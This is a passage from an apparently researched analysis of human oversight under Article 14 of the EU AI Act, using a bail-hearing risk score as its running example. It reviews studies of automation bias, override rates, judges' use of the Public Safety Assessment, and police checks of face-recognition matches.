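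The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also leaves room for argument. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers conclude that providers will not have to implement every item on the list in every system (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). This is sensible for the stop button, which matters for a robot arm but hardly for a number in a court file. But the company could also argue that training every judge in the tool's weaknesses would be disproportionate. The court could reply that paragraph 3 links the amount of oversight to the risk, and few risks under the Act are more serious than the loss of liberty.

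Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list as a loose collection of items, some concrete, such as a stop button, and others open, such as an understanding of limitations. They point out that it does not mention the system's input. If the clerk at the hearing has entered another man's missed court date, the judge may interpret the seven perfectly and still detain the defendant because of that error. Article 26(4), on the European Commission's page about deployers, requires input data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but a missed court date is relevant information even when it belongs to somebody else.

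### One decision or the whole system

Article 14 does not specify whether the overseer should review each output or supervise the system as a whole. The five abilities fit both jobs, because monitoring for anomalies is mostly a task for someone who sees many cases, while overruling the output "in any particular situation" falls to the person deciding that case.

Suppose a software update makes the tool count every missed court date twice. A judge who sees three scores a day may never notice, but an administrator who compares this month's average score with last month's probably would. The administrator would not learn, as the judge might, that one defendant missed his court date because he was in hospital. A court that takes oversight seriously would need both people, but it could plausibly claim that having only one of them is enough to comply with Article 14.

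Article 14 also leaves open when the overseer must step in. The overseer must be able to "disregard" an output, which happens before the decision, or "reverse" it, which may happen afterwards. A later correction may be good enough for a rejected job application, but a defendant whose detention a judge reverses after two weeks has already spent that time in a cell.

Paragraph 1 requires that oversight be possible while the system is "in use". Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find this phrase of little help by itself. They infer from Article 14 as a whole, read with the duty of continuous risk management in Article 9, that oversight must be possible continuously, from first use until shutdown. They find it unclear how long a human intervention should last and what should trigger it. They accept that a law for all sectors could not prescribe a number of minutes, but argue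 that it could have required *sufficient* time for the system in question. If a court hears 24 detention cases in four hours, the judge has ten minutes for each, including the lawyers' arguments. Article 14 does not directly address whether a judge can oversee the system in that time.

Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. Corrêa and colleagues cite GDPR guidance from European data protection authorities, which distinguishes meaningful oversight from a "token gesture" by whether the human has the authority and competence to change the decision. This test would exclude a clerk who only copies the score into the file, but not a judge who has the power to depart from the score and never does.

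In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to the popular phrase "human in the loop". They think it reassures people without specifying what the human does, and blurs the difference between receiving information and controlling something. A judge who reads the score is "in the loop" the way a colleague copied into an email is, but may have no influence on the result. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it. Article 14 is more specific than the slogan because it lists abilities, but an ability to overrule is not evidence that the human has an effect.

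### The two-person check for biometric identification

In Article 14(5), lawmakers settled several of these questions for remote biometric identification, which police use, for example, to search a database for a face from a security camera. The deployer may not act on any match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No comparable requirement applies to systems that produce risk scores.

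The word "separately" was not in the 2021 draft, and it could make a large difference. Suppose an officer misses one false match in ten. If a second officer is equally good and makes independent mistakes, only one false match in a hundred will get past both. If the second officer sees that a colleague has approved the match and just agrees, the two together still miss one in ten. The gain depends on reading "separately" as "separately from each other". A police force might instead read it as "separately from the system" and let both officers look at the same screen together.

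The second part of Article 14(5) lifts the requirement for two checks in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act contains no criteria for deciding when two checks are disproportionate. A national parliament could therefore exempt the police from the most precise safeguard in Article 14, although they are the deployers most likely to arrest someone because of a false match.

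A weaker rule would remain for searches of recorded images. Article 26(10) prohibits law enforcement authorities from making a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the search system. A single officer might satisfy this rule by comparing the two faces or noting that the suspect lives nearby.

### The deployer's duty to choose a suitable person

The 2021 draft did not oblige the court to choose a competent overseer. Its Article 29 required users to follow the instructions for use and let them decide how to organise their staff. As Sterz and colleagues note, the Commission mentioned the overseer's competence only in a recital, which is not binding. Article 26(2) now requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This change probably strengthens the draft's oversight provisions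 more than any other, because a well-designed interface does not help an overseer who lacks the authority to overrule the system.

The judge has the authority but may lack the competence, because legal training does not usually teach people how to interpret a reoffending rate. Support might mean access to a statistician or fewer hearings. However, the Act sets no threshold for what support is "necessary", and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves compliance. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person is competent or has any support.

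Corrêa and colleagues see a further problem in how the Act divides the work. The provider identifies the oversight measures but may know little about the place where people will use the system. The deployer knows the place but mostly carries out the provider's measures. The Act does not oblige the two to cooperate before first use, although providers must monitor their systems afterwards and can learn from deployers then. For example, a provider might recommend that judges spend 20 minutes on each file, unaware that the court using the system allows ten. Corrêa and colleagues worry that the burden will fall on the individual overseer, whom they call the last and weakest link in the chain.

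### Four aims that need different arrangements

Corrêa and colleagues identify three reasons for human oversight in the literature: to correct errors and bias, to keep a human responsible, and to bring in empathy for individual circumstances. Wilson and colleagues add dignity, which they take from the debate about autonomous weapons. In court, this concern would be that a calculation should not decide a person's liberty, even if it is correct. Each of the four aims would lead to a different arrangement at the detention hearing.

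| Aim | What the court would arrange |
|---|---|
| Reduce error | The judge records his own estimate before he sees the score and departs from the score only where he has information that the tool lacks. Someone later compares the decisions with what happened. |
| Preserve dignity | The judge hears the defendant in person and makes the decision himself, even if the tool alone would make fewer mistakes. |
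| Fix responsibility | One named judge has real power to depart from the score and signs written reasons that state how he used it. |
| Allow for individual circumstances | The defence has time to present facts outside the tool's five inputs, and the judge can depart from the score without special permission. |

The arrangements partly conflict. A court that cares only about error should restrict departures from the score if judges who depart from it make more mistakes on average than the tool. But departures should stay easy if the court cares about individual circumstances, because no list of permitted reasons will include every hospital stay or family emergency. Requiring judges to give reasons for every departure helps establish who is responsible, but it also makes agreeing with the tool the easier option for a judge who has only ten minutes.

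Article 14(2) gives some guidance on the purpose of human oversight, because it refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reducing error and discrimination fits this most easily. Protecting dignity and a fair trial is not excluded, since both are also fundamental rights in the EU. But the article does not rank these aims, which leaves "human oversight" ambiguous. A court would have to decide what the oversight was for as well as how much it wanted.

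### When is an overseer effective?

Sterz and colleagues choose one aim, the reduction of risk, and work out what a person would need to achieve it. On their account, someone is effective as an overseer if and only if four conditions hold:

1. Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
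3. Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

The judge easily meets the first condition. He cannot change how the tool works, but he can ignore the score and release the defendant. Sterz and colleagues consider a similar power sufficient for a tool that assesses university applications, if the overseer can also report problems to the provider. The judge would fail the condition if he could depart from the score only in theory, for example because a higher court reversed every release of a defendant with a score of seven.

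Epistemic access is the most doubtful condition in this case. A judge who sees only "seven, high" does not know how often such defendants reoffend or whether the clerk's entries are correct. A high score may also affect how he reads everything else, leading him to pay more attention to the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues use a reoffending score as their example of this effect, called anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later judgements towards it. They discuss showing the output only after the overseer has formed a view, which is possible in a detention hearing if the company has designed the software to allow it.

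Sterz and colleagues include ordinary exhaustion and loss of attention among the things that can weaken self-control. A judge at the end of a long list of hearings may intend to examine each score but no longer be able to.

An overseer's intentions depend partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer is also the decision-maker who uses the system, as the judge is. Their example is a personnel manager who must correct unfair recommendations and also hire the best candidates. The judge might similarly want to question the score but also to finish the day's cases on time. Accountability could make matters worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a judge who must file a report after overruling the tool may leave a doubtful score alone. He may also expect more criticism for releasing a man with a high score who reoffends than for detaining one who would not have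 reoffended.

Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible. This is awkward for courts that appoint an overseer mainly so that somebody will be answerable. If the judge could not have known that the score was wrong, he was not morally responsible for failing to correct it, even if his name is on the decision. The law may treat him differently, and Sterz and colleagues caution against applying their definition directly in law.

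Most of the conditions correspond to something in Articles 14 and 26, but Sterz and colleagues find little about intentions in the Act, which regulates what people do rather than what they want. Their account is more useful than the list in Article 14(4) for finding out why oversight fails, but it sets no threshold. The first two conditions require "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much is enough in a given setting.

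### Automation bias: the provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers singled out this bias.

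Their main objection is that the duty should not fall on the provider alone. Psychologists attribute automation bias to many causes. The provider controls some, such as the interface and the instructions, but others, including workload, training, time pressure and the social environment, depend on the deployer. In the detention hearing, the company can decide whether "high" appears in large red letters, but not how many cases the judge hears in a morning. Yet Article 14 names only the provider's duty, and Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

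Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by reading the two articles together. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" training and support under Article 26(2) should include help against it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This interpretation is reasonable, but no court has yet confirmed it, and a deployer could reply that lawmakers could easily have written this duty into the Act if they had wanted to impose it.

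A second difficulty is the word "aware". The company could consider its duty done once it has printed a warning that people tend to trust computers too much. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. They also note that a lighter workload may reduce the bias without making anybody more aware of it. Warnings could even make overseers distrust good outputs. This would not always benefit defendants, because a judge who distrusts the tool may disregard a correct score of two and detain a man who posed little risk.

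Enforcement would be hard because automation bias can rarely be proved from a single decision. A judge who agrees with a high score may have reached the same view from the file. Researchers usually need many decisions and a controlled comparison to detect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps in the logs. If the logs showed that a judge opened and approved 30 scores within five minutes, an expert could cite that as some evidence of automation bias.

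Proof also requires some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings have no such standard outside the procedure itself, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was wrong. Their argument is persuasive about whether detention was justified, but less so about simple mistakes. Anyone can establish that a missed court date belonged to another man, and a judge who overlooked this relied on a score that was wrong by any standard.

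### Checklists and tests as proof of compliance

A provider or a court that wants to prove its oversight is effective could document its arrangements or test them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, has received adequate training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules. But a court could tick all three items after a half-day course without anyone knowing whether its judges ever notice a wrong score. More detailed items would help somewhat, although there is no obvious point at which the list would cover everything that might matter.

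The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. A court could, for instance, give a judge 40 files from closed cases, ten of them with a wrong score planted. It could then repeat the exercise with the score hidden until the judge has recorded his own view, to see which arrangement works better. The court would also have to count the correct scores he rejects, because a judge who rejects all 40 will catch every error.

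Langer and colleagues stress how much work this takes. It requires people who know how to run such studies, and results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether the court must repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the judge catches eight of the ten planted errors, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise regard testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will prescribe it for all high-risk systems. They suggest a less demanding option, a checklist based on current research and verified by psychologists.

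Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, using a test where the checklist gives no clear result. For detention decisions, the case for testing seems stronger than they suggest, because a checklist could give a clear result and still be wrong about the judge. But if a test showed that judges catch 80% of wrong scores, someone would still have to decide whether 80% is effective. The test would also measure only the reduction of error, so a judge could pass without ever listening to a defendant.

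### Why some vagueness is useful

Sterz and colleagues defend a degree of vagueness in the idea of effective oversight, including in their own definition. A law that prescribed the details of oversight for one kind of system would regulate another badly. A factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button that the overseer can reach in a fraction of a second, while the overseer of an admissions tool instead needs time to read the applications. Langer and colleagues make a similar comparison between self-driving cars, which may require long periods of vigilance, and hiring, where overseers may need training in ethical reasoning.

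The argument is sound, but it justifies only part of Article 14. Lawmakers could have required sufficient time without setting a number of minutes, as Corrêa and colleagues propose. "Sufficient" would be vague, but a defence lawyer could still use it to argue that ten minutes is too short. Article 14(5) also shows that a general law can contain a precise rule for one use where lawmakers consider the stakes high enough.

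Sterz and colleagues accept that the flexibility creates legal uncertainty. Technical standards may reduce it, but a court applying paragraph 1 will still need to decide what "effective" means. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a deployer could afterwards justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

Flexible wording also gives power to whoever adapts it to the setting. Under Article 14(3), the company selling the tool makes the first choice of oversight measures before putting it on the market, and that company may never have seen a detention hearing in the court that buys the tool.

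## What happens when people oversee risk scores and face matches

Article 14 makes the overseer the last safeguard against a system's mistakes, so it matters whether overseers notice them. A judge may follow a wrong score and detain a man who would have stayed out of trouble, or overrule a right score and detain one whom the tool correctly rated as safe. Automation bias, the only bias that Article 14 names, explains why people follow wrong scores but not why they overrule right ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people often accept a model's incorrect advice but also ignore good advice. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is correct.

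### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Authorities can easily count how often officials depart from a tool's recommendation. This override rate reveals little by itself. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations to release or detain, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong, and four judges review all of them:

| Judge | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right recommendations overruled | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
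|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5% | 15 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 20% | 14 |

Judges B and C have the same override rate, but B's overrides halve the number of errors, while C's add five. Judge D catches most of the tool's mistakes and still does worse than A, who never overrides it. A low override rate can therefore mean that the tool is good, that the judge intervenes rarely but well, or that the judge has stopped paying attention.

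To tell these apart, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong. A score of seven describes how often people like the defendant reoffend, so it isn't wrong just because one defendant with that score stays out of trouble. Most researchers therefore assess the recommendation or the decision, and compare it with what the defendant would have done if released. They can observe this only for people whom the judge did release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every study of real bail decisions.

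### Randomised trials in Utah and Dane County

The most direct evidence comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of US jurisdictions use for bail decisions. It combines a defendant's age with eight items from the criminal record to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from one to six, and to flag a risk of violent crime. Local rules convert these results into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

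*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from four counties in Utah. The researchers randomly selected the defendants whose judges would see the PSA, and analysed 9,855 first arrests. The judges made these decisions at a computer, using the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history they looked up. There was no hearing, so nobody spoke for the defendant.

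The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, and seeing its recommendations changed their decisions only moderately. The trial's figures imply that when the PSA favoured release without bail, judges who had not seen its recommendation imposed cash bail in about 80% of cases, compared with about 72% for judges who had. Judges who saw the recommendations departed from them in roughly 52% of all cases, so they were clearly not following the tool blindly.

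The judges may instead have overruled many correct recommendations. When they saw a recommendation to release and imposed bail anyway, 14.8% of defendants were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8% when they agreed to release. The judges apparently picked out a slightly riskier group, but about 85% of that group had no new arrest. This does not prove that bail was unnecessary, because it may have kept some of them from offending. For this reason, Imai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the raw rates.

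They also question what an overseer can learn from a risk score. A score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing. Some defendants would offend with or without bail, and others would not offend either way. Bail prevents some people from offending and makes matters worse for others. Two defendants with the same score can belong to different groups, so a judge who treats them differently is not necessarily making a mistake.

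Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends partly on how much weight one gives to the harm of unnecessary bail. It made judges more lenient, so the more weight this harm gets, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Imai and colleagues work out which weights favour which arrangement, but for some weights the data do not show which is better.

An earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was closer to the running example because officials decided at a hearing with lawyers present. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the official saw the PSA.

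Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. They used the random allocation to get around the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, 75 of whom would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 60 of these 75 without the tool and 63 with it, so unnecessary bail falls from 15 cases to 12. Researchers do not know the number 75, but they can calculate the fall of three cases from the 60 and the 63.

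Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in a judge's decisions when the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge and the tool disagreed in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and in about 25% when the judge had. The extra agreement did not reduce the rate of wrong decisions, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge was right to depart from the tool.

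However, the tool alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended than the judge did, with an especially large difference for non-white defendants. For violent crime, the analysis favours the judge over the tool if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least 0.35 times as much as one release followed by a violent offence. A court that considered unnecessary bail much less serious than that could not tell from these data which was better.

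The final results confirmed that the tool had changed decisions but not outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) compared hearings with and without the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among defendants with a score of five for new crime, officials who saw the PSA released 45% without cash bail, compared with 58% when officials did not see it. Among all defendants, 28% in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of a new offence before their case ended, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

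Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and that bail had little effect on defendants' behaviour. They estimate that bail would have prevented only about 5% of defendants from offending or missing court. If they are right, the trial is weak evidence about the officials' skill as overseers, because even a perfect overseer could have achieved little with a poor risk score and ineffective bail.

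### Judges who override the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail decisions made with a locally developed risk score in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. Judges overrode the score's recommendations in 18% of cases, including about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

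Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the tool scored as lowest risk would have done so if released, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

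Judges detained some people whom the tool would have released, and Angelova and colleagues could not observe what those people would have done if released. To estimate this, they used the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Very lenient judges release almost everyone with a given score, so the people they release behave much like everyone with that score would. The researchers extrapolated from these patterns to estimate the missing outcomes.

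In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the judges' discretion increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and detained more low-risk people.

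This seems to contradict the finding from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. The results differ partly because Angelova and colleagues removed differences in severity from their comparison, while the Dane County study did not. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the Dane County judge imposed it, so it produced more unnecessary bail. The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed and tested its score on its own defendants, while the PSA uses the same scoring everywhere and seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County.

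The results from the mid-Atlantic city also apply only partly to Europe. The judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. A European judge must also ask whether detention is proportionate. If she releases a single parent accused of a minor theft and the parent later misses court, she may have applied the law correctly and still be counted as a poor predictor.

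### Why judges follow a score

A judge may agree with a risk score because he finds it convincing or because he wants protection from criticism. In a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, the economist Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks judges expected less blame for mistakes when they had a recommendation, because they could point to the tool if a defendant it rated as safe later committed a crime.

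PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing that shows how this might look in practice. The defendant had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the public defender asked for release without it. The official in charge called it a "close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The official may have followed the tool because it was the best available tie-breaker, or just because that decision was the easiest to defend. We can't tell which from the transcript alone. If judges follow the tool mainly to avoid blame, training them about automation bias would not help much.

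The way a tool presents its output can also mislead. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychologists have found that mock jurors greatly overestimate the probability behind a label such as "high risk". If 30% of defendants who score seven reoffend, a judge who sees "seven, high" may assume a much higher rate. The judge would then rely too much on a correct score, and an audit of the tool's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

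Judges' use of a tool can also change over time. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who evaluated the reform in 2018, found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people before trial. The judges then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A test of oversight in the first months after a court starts using a tool could therefore give a misleading picture of how judges use it a few years later.

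### Low override rates in Spain

Officials in Spain rarely reject the results of two risk assessment tools. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend, and its results can influence parole decisions. The Catalan government has reported that staff disagreed with RisCanvi in only 3.2% of cases. The Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Published figures indicate that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases, although they could raise it.

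Such numbers are a reason to investigate, but they are not proof of automation bias, as critics often assume they are. Judge B in the table above also has an override rate of 5%, and Angelova and colleagues found that, among real judges, the best and the worst had similar rates. The rates in Spain may also understate how much influence officials have. A prison psychologist who disagrees with a likely result could change it by answering a question in the assessment differently, which would not count as an override.

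If staff follow a RisCanvi score that is too high, a prisoner may stay in prison longer than necessary. Following a VioGén score that is too low may leave a woman without protection from a violent man. To find out whether its staff catch these errors, an authority would have to examine a sample of cases independently, including cases in which nobody disagreed with the tool.

### Experiments on discriminatory and faulty advice

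In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre deliberately built a faulty system and observed which of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany noticed (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the participants earned more if they chose well.

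One group decided without AI. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. Participants saw how each characteristic had influenced the recommendation. The researchers also told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system no longer did, and those who used the discriminatory system discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias about nationality. Warnings and explanations, which the company in the running example might offer as its main defence against automation bias, were not enough.

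However, the participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret their results more as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, than as automation bias. The professionals overruled much useful advice but were still influenced by the discrimination in it, so a high override rate does not protect people against a biased system either.

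Unlike in a detention hearing, nobody's freedom was at stake in the experiment, and the participants played for only a few euros. They also had no information about the applicants beyond what the system had, so the experiment could not show whether overseers add useful information of their own. The 13 professionals interviewed said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

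A 2019 experiment on criminal justice had similarly discouraging results. The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether real defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also pushed their estimates upwards more strongly for Black defendants. The participants were not judges, but they had plenty of time and no reason to fear criticism.

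The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a US child protection hotline, where call workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the workers' decisions, making use of a technical fault that had caused the hotline's risk assessment tool to display some wrong scores. The decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but the workers were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records. This probably explains much of the difference from laboratory studies, where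 participants usually have nothing to check the advice against.

That explanation also fits the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, and Moore and colleagues' advice that judges should consider facts about a defendant that the tool lacks. In the running example, the defence lawyer may be most likely to supply such facts. A judge who decides from a file before the lawyer has spoken, as judges did in Utah, is much less likely to notice that the missed court date belongs to another man.

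### Face matches in London

Live face recognition gives the overseer a different task. A camera scans passers-by and alerts the police when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Officers compare the two images and decide, often within seconds, whether to stop the person.

The sociologist Pete Fussey and the lawyer Daragh Murray observed the Metropolitan Police's trials in London and published their evaluation in 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26. Officers lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that eight of those stopped had been matched correctly and 14 had not.

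The officers did not approve every alert, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong ones. A police officer who follows a wrong match usually finds out within minutes by checking the person's identity, whereas a judge who follows a wrong score may never find out. It is harder for officers to discover that they rejected a correct match, because the wanted person walks on. The published numbers therefore measure how often officers followed a wrong match, but not how many of the 16 alerts they rejected were correct.

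The technology has improved much since then. In its report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, and 962 arrests. These totals measure the combined performance of the whole operation, including the cameras, the watchlist and the officers. To assess the officers' oversight separately, we would need to know how many false alerts they dismissed before stopping anyone, and how many correct alerts they dismissed. With so few false alerts, even a full year provides little data on how officers handle them. Officers who almost never see a wrong match might also get worse at recognising one.

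### Does oversight legitimise flawed tools?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green criticized government policies that require human oversight of algorithms more broadly. As Wilson and colleagues report, he objects that these policies rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the policies let an agency adopt a flawed tool because a human will supposedly catch its errors, and later avoid responsibility because a human made the decision. On this view, an oversight requirement can be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to prove that the tool was good enough.

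*State v. Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score calculated by a secret method, partly because the sentencing judge had also relied on other factors, although the judge could hardly have found an error in the score.

The research supports Green's first claim more clearly than his second. Overseers in Utah, Dane County, the mid-Atlantic city and the laboratory did not reliably correct the tools they worked with. But these studies did not examine whether agencies buy worse tools when the law requires a human overseer, which would take a comparison of agencies with and without that requirement. *Loomis* is only one case, and the court also ordered warnings about the tool's limitations.

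The hotline workers and the best 10% of judges are evidence that some people can oversee algorithms. The overseers' failures also do not mean that a court should let the tool decide alone, which in Dane County would have led to more unnecessary bail. A review of more than 100 experiments, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, suggests that the value of combining humans and AI depends on which is better at the task. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was better at the task, and to lose accuracy when the AI was better.

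These objections don't undermine Green's practical proposal that agencies produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt a tool. Walter (2023) similarly argued, about the draft AI Act, that legislators should rely on human monitors only where the monitors have been shown to prevent harm in the case at hand. The hotline workers might pass such a test, but most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would not.

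### Effective compared with what?

To carry out such a test, a court would first have to decide what to compare the overseer with. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which could mean at least two things: that the judge makes fewer errors with the tool than the tool would make alone, or that the judge makes fewer errors with the tool than without it. In Dane County, the judge with the PSA imposed less unnecessary bail than the PSA alone would have done, but did no better than the judge without it. That arrangement would meet the first standard, at least if the court cares mainly about unnecessary bail, but not the second.

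This makes "effective" ambiguous as well as vague. Article 14(2) partly supports the first reading, because it describes oversight as a way to reduce the risks of using the system. The defendant has more reason to care about the second. If the court was just as accurate before it bought the tool, he gains nothing from a judge who can correct some of the tool's mistakes.

The court would also have to decide what counts as an error. This is especially hard when the concern is discrimination, because fairness has several competing definitions. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the deployer's overseer would be bound by the provider's definition. If the provider considers its score fair and the judge disagrees, an override could correct an error under the judge's definition but introduce one under the provider's.

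A court's average results can hide large differences between its judges. One excellent judge might offset several who overrule the tool at random, but this would not help the defendants who appear before the others. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit every judge, and suggest that most would do better to follow the tool strictly, while the best should remain free to depart from it. A court could hardly adopt this rule openly, since it would give judges different powers according to their test results and might threaten their independence. Teaching the weaker judges what the better ones look for seems more realistic, although Angelova and colleagues did not test whether this works.

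Making the tool more accurate may not make oversight easier. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who received lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven mainly by the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua suggests that people and AI may sometimes achieve the best combined result with a worse AI. Courts should not buy a bad risk score to keep judges attentive, but a provider that improves its tool cannot assume that earlier evidence about the overseers still holds.

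A more practical idea is to tell judges when a prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, withholding uncertain predictions and displaying them with a yellow flag, and use a reoffending score as one example. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which peaks at 1 when the model gives a 50% chance of reoffending, is about 0.47 at 90%, and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. A court that set the entropy threshold at 0.9 would flag a 50% prediction but not a 90% one.

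Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds. Models are often less certain about groups with little data, so withholding uncertain predictions could give members of these groups a different kind of decision from everyone else. But the researchers consider it an open question whether flags improve decisions. A flag would also miss some of the errors that matter most at a hearing. If the clerk has entered another man's missed court dates, the model may still be quite certain, and the judge would see a high score with no warning.

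## Accuracy: which errors are counted, and against what

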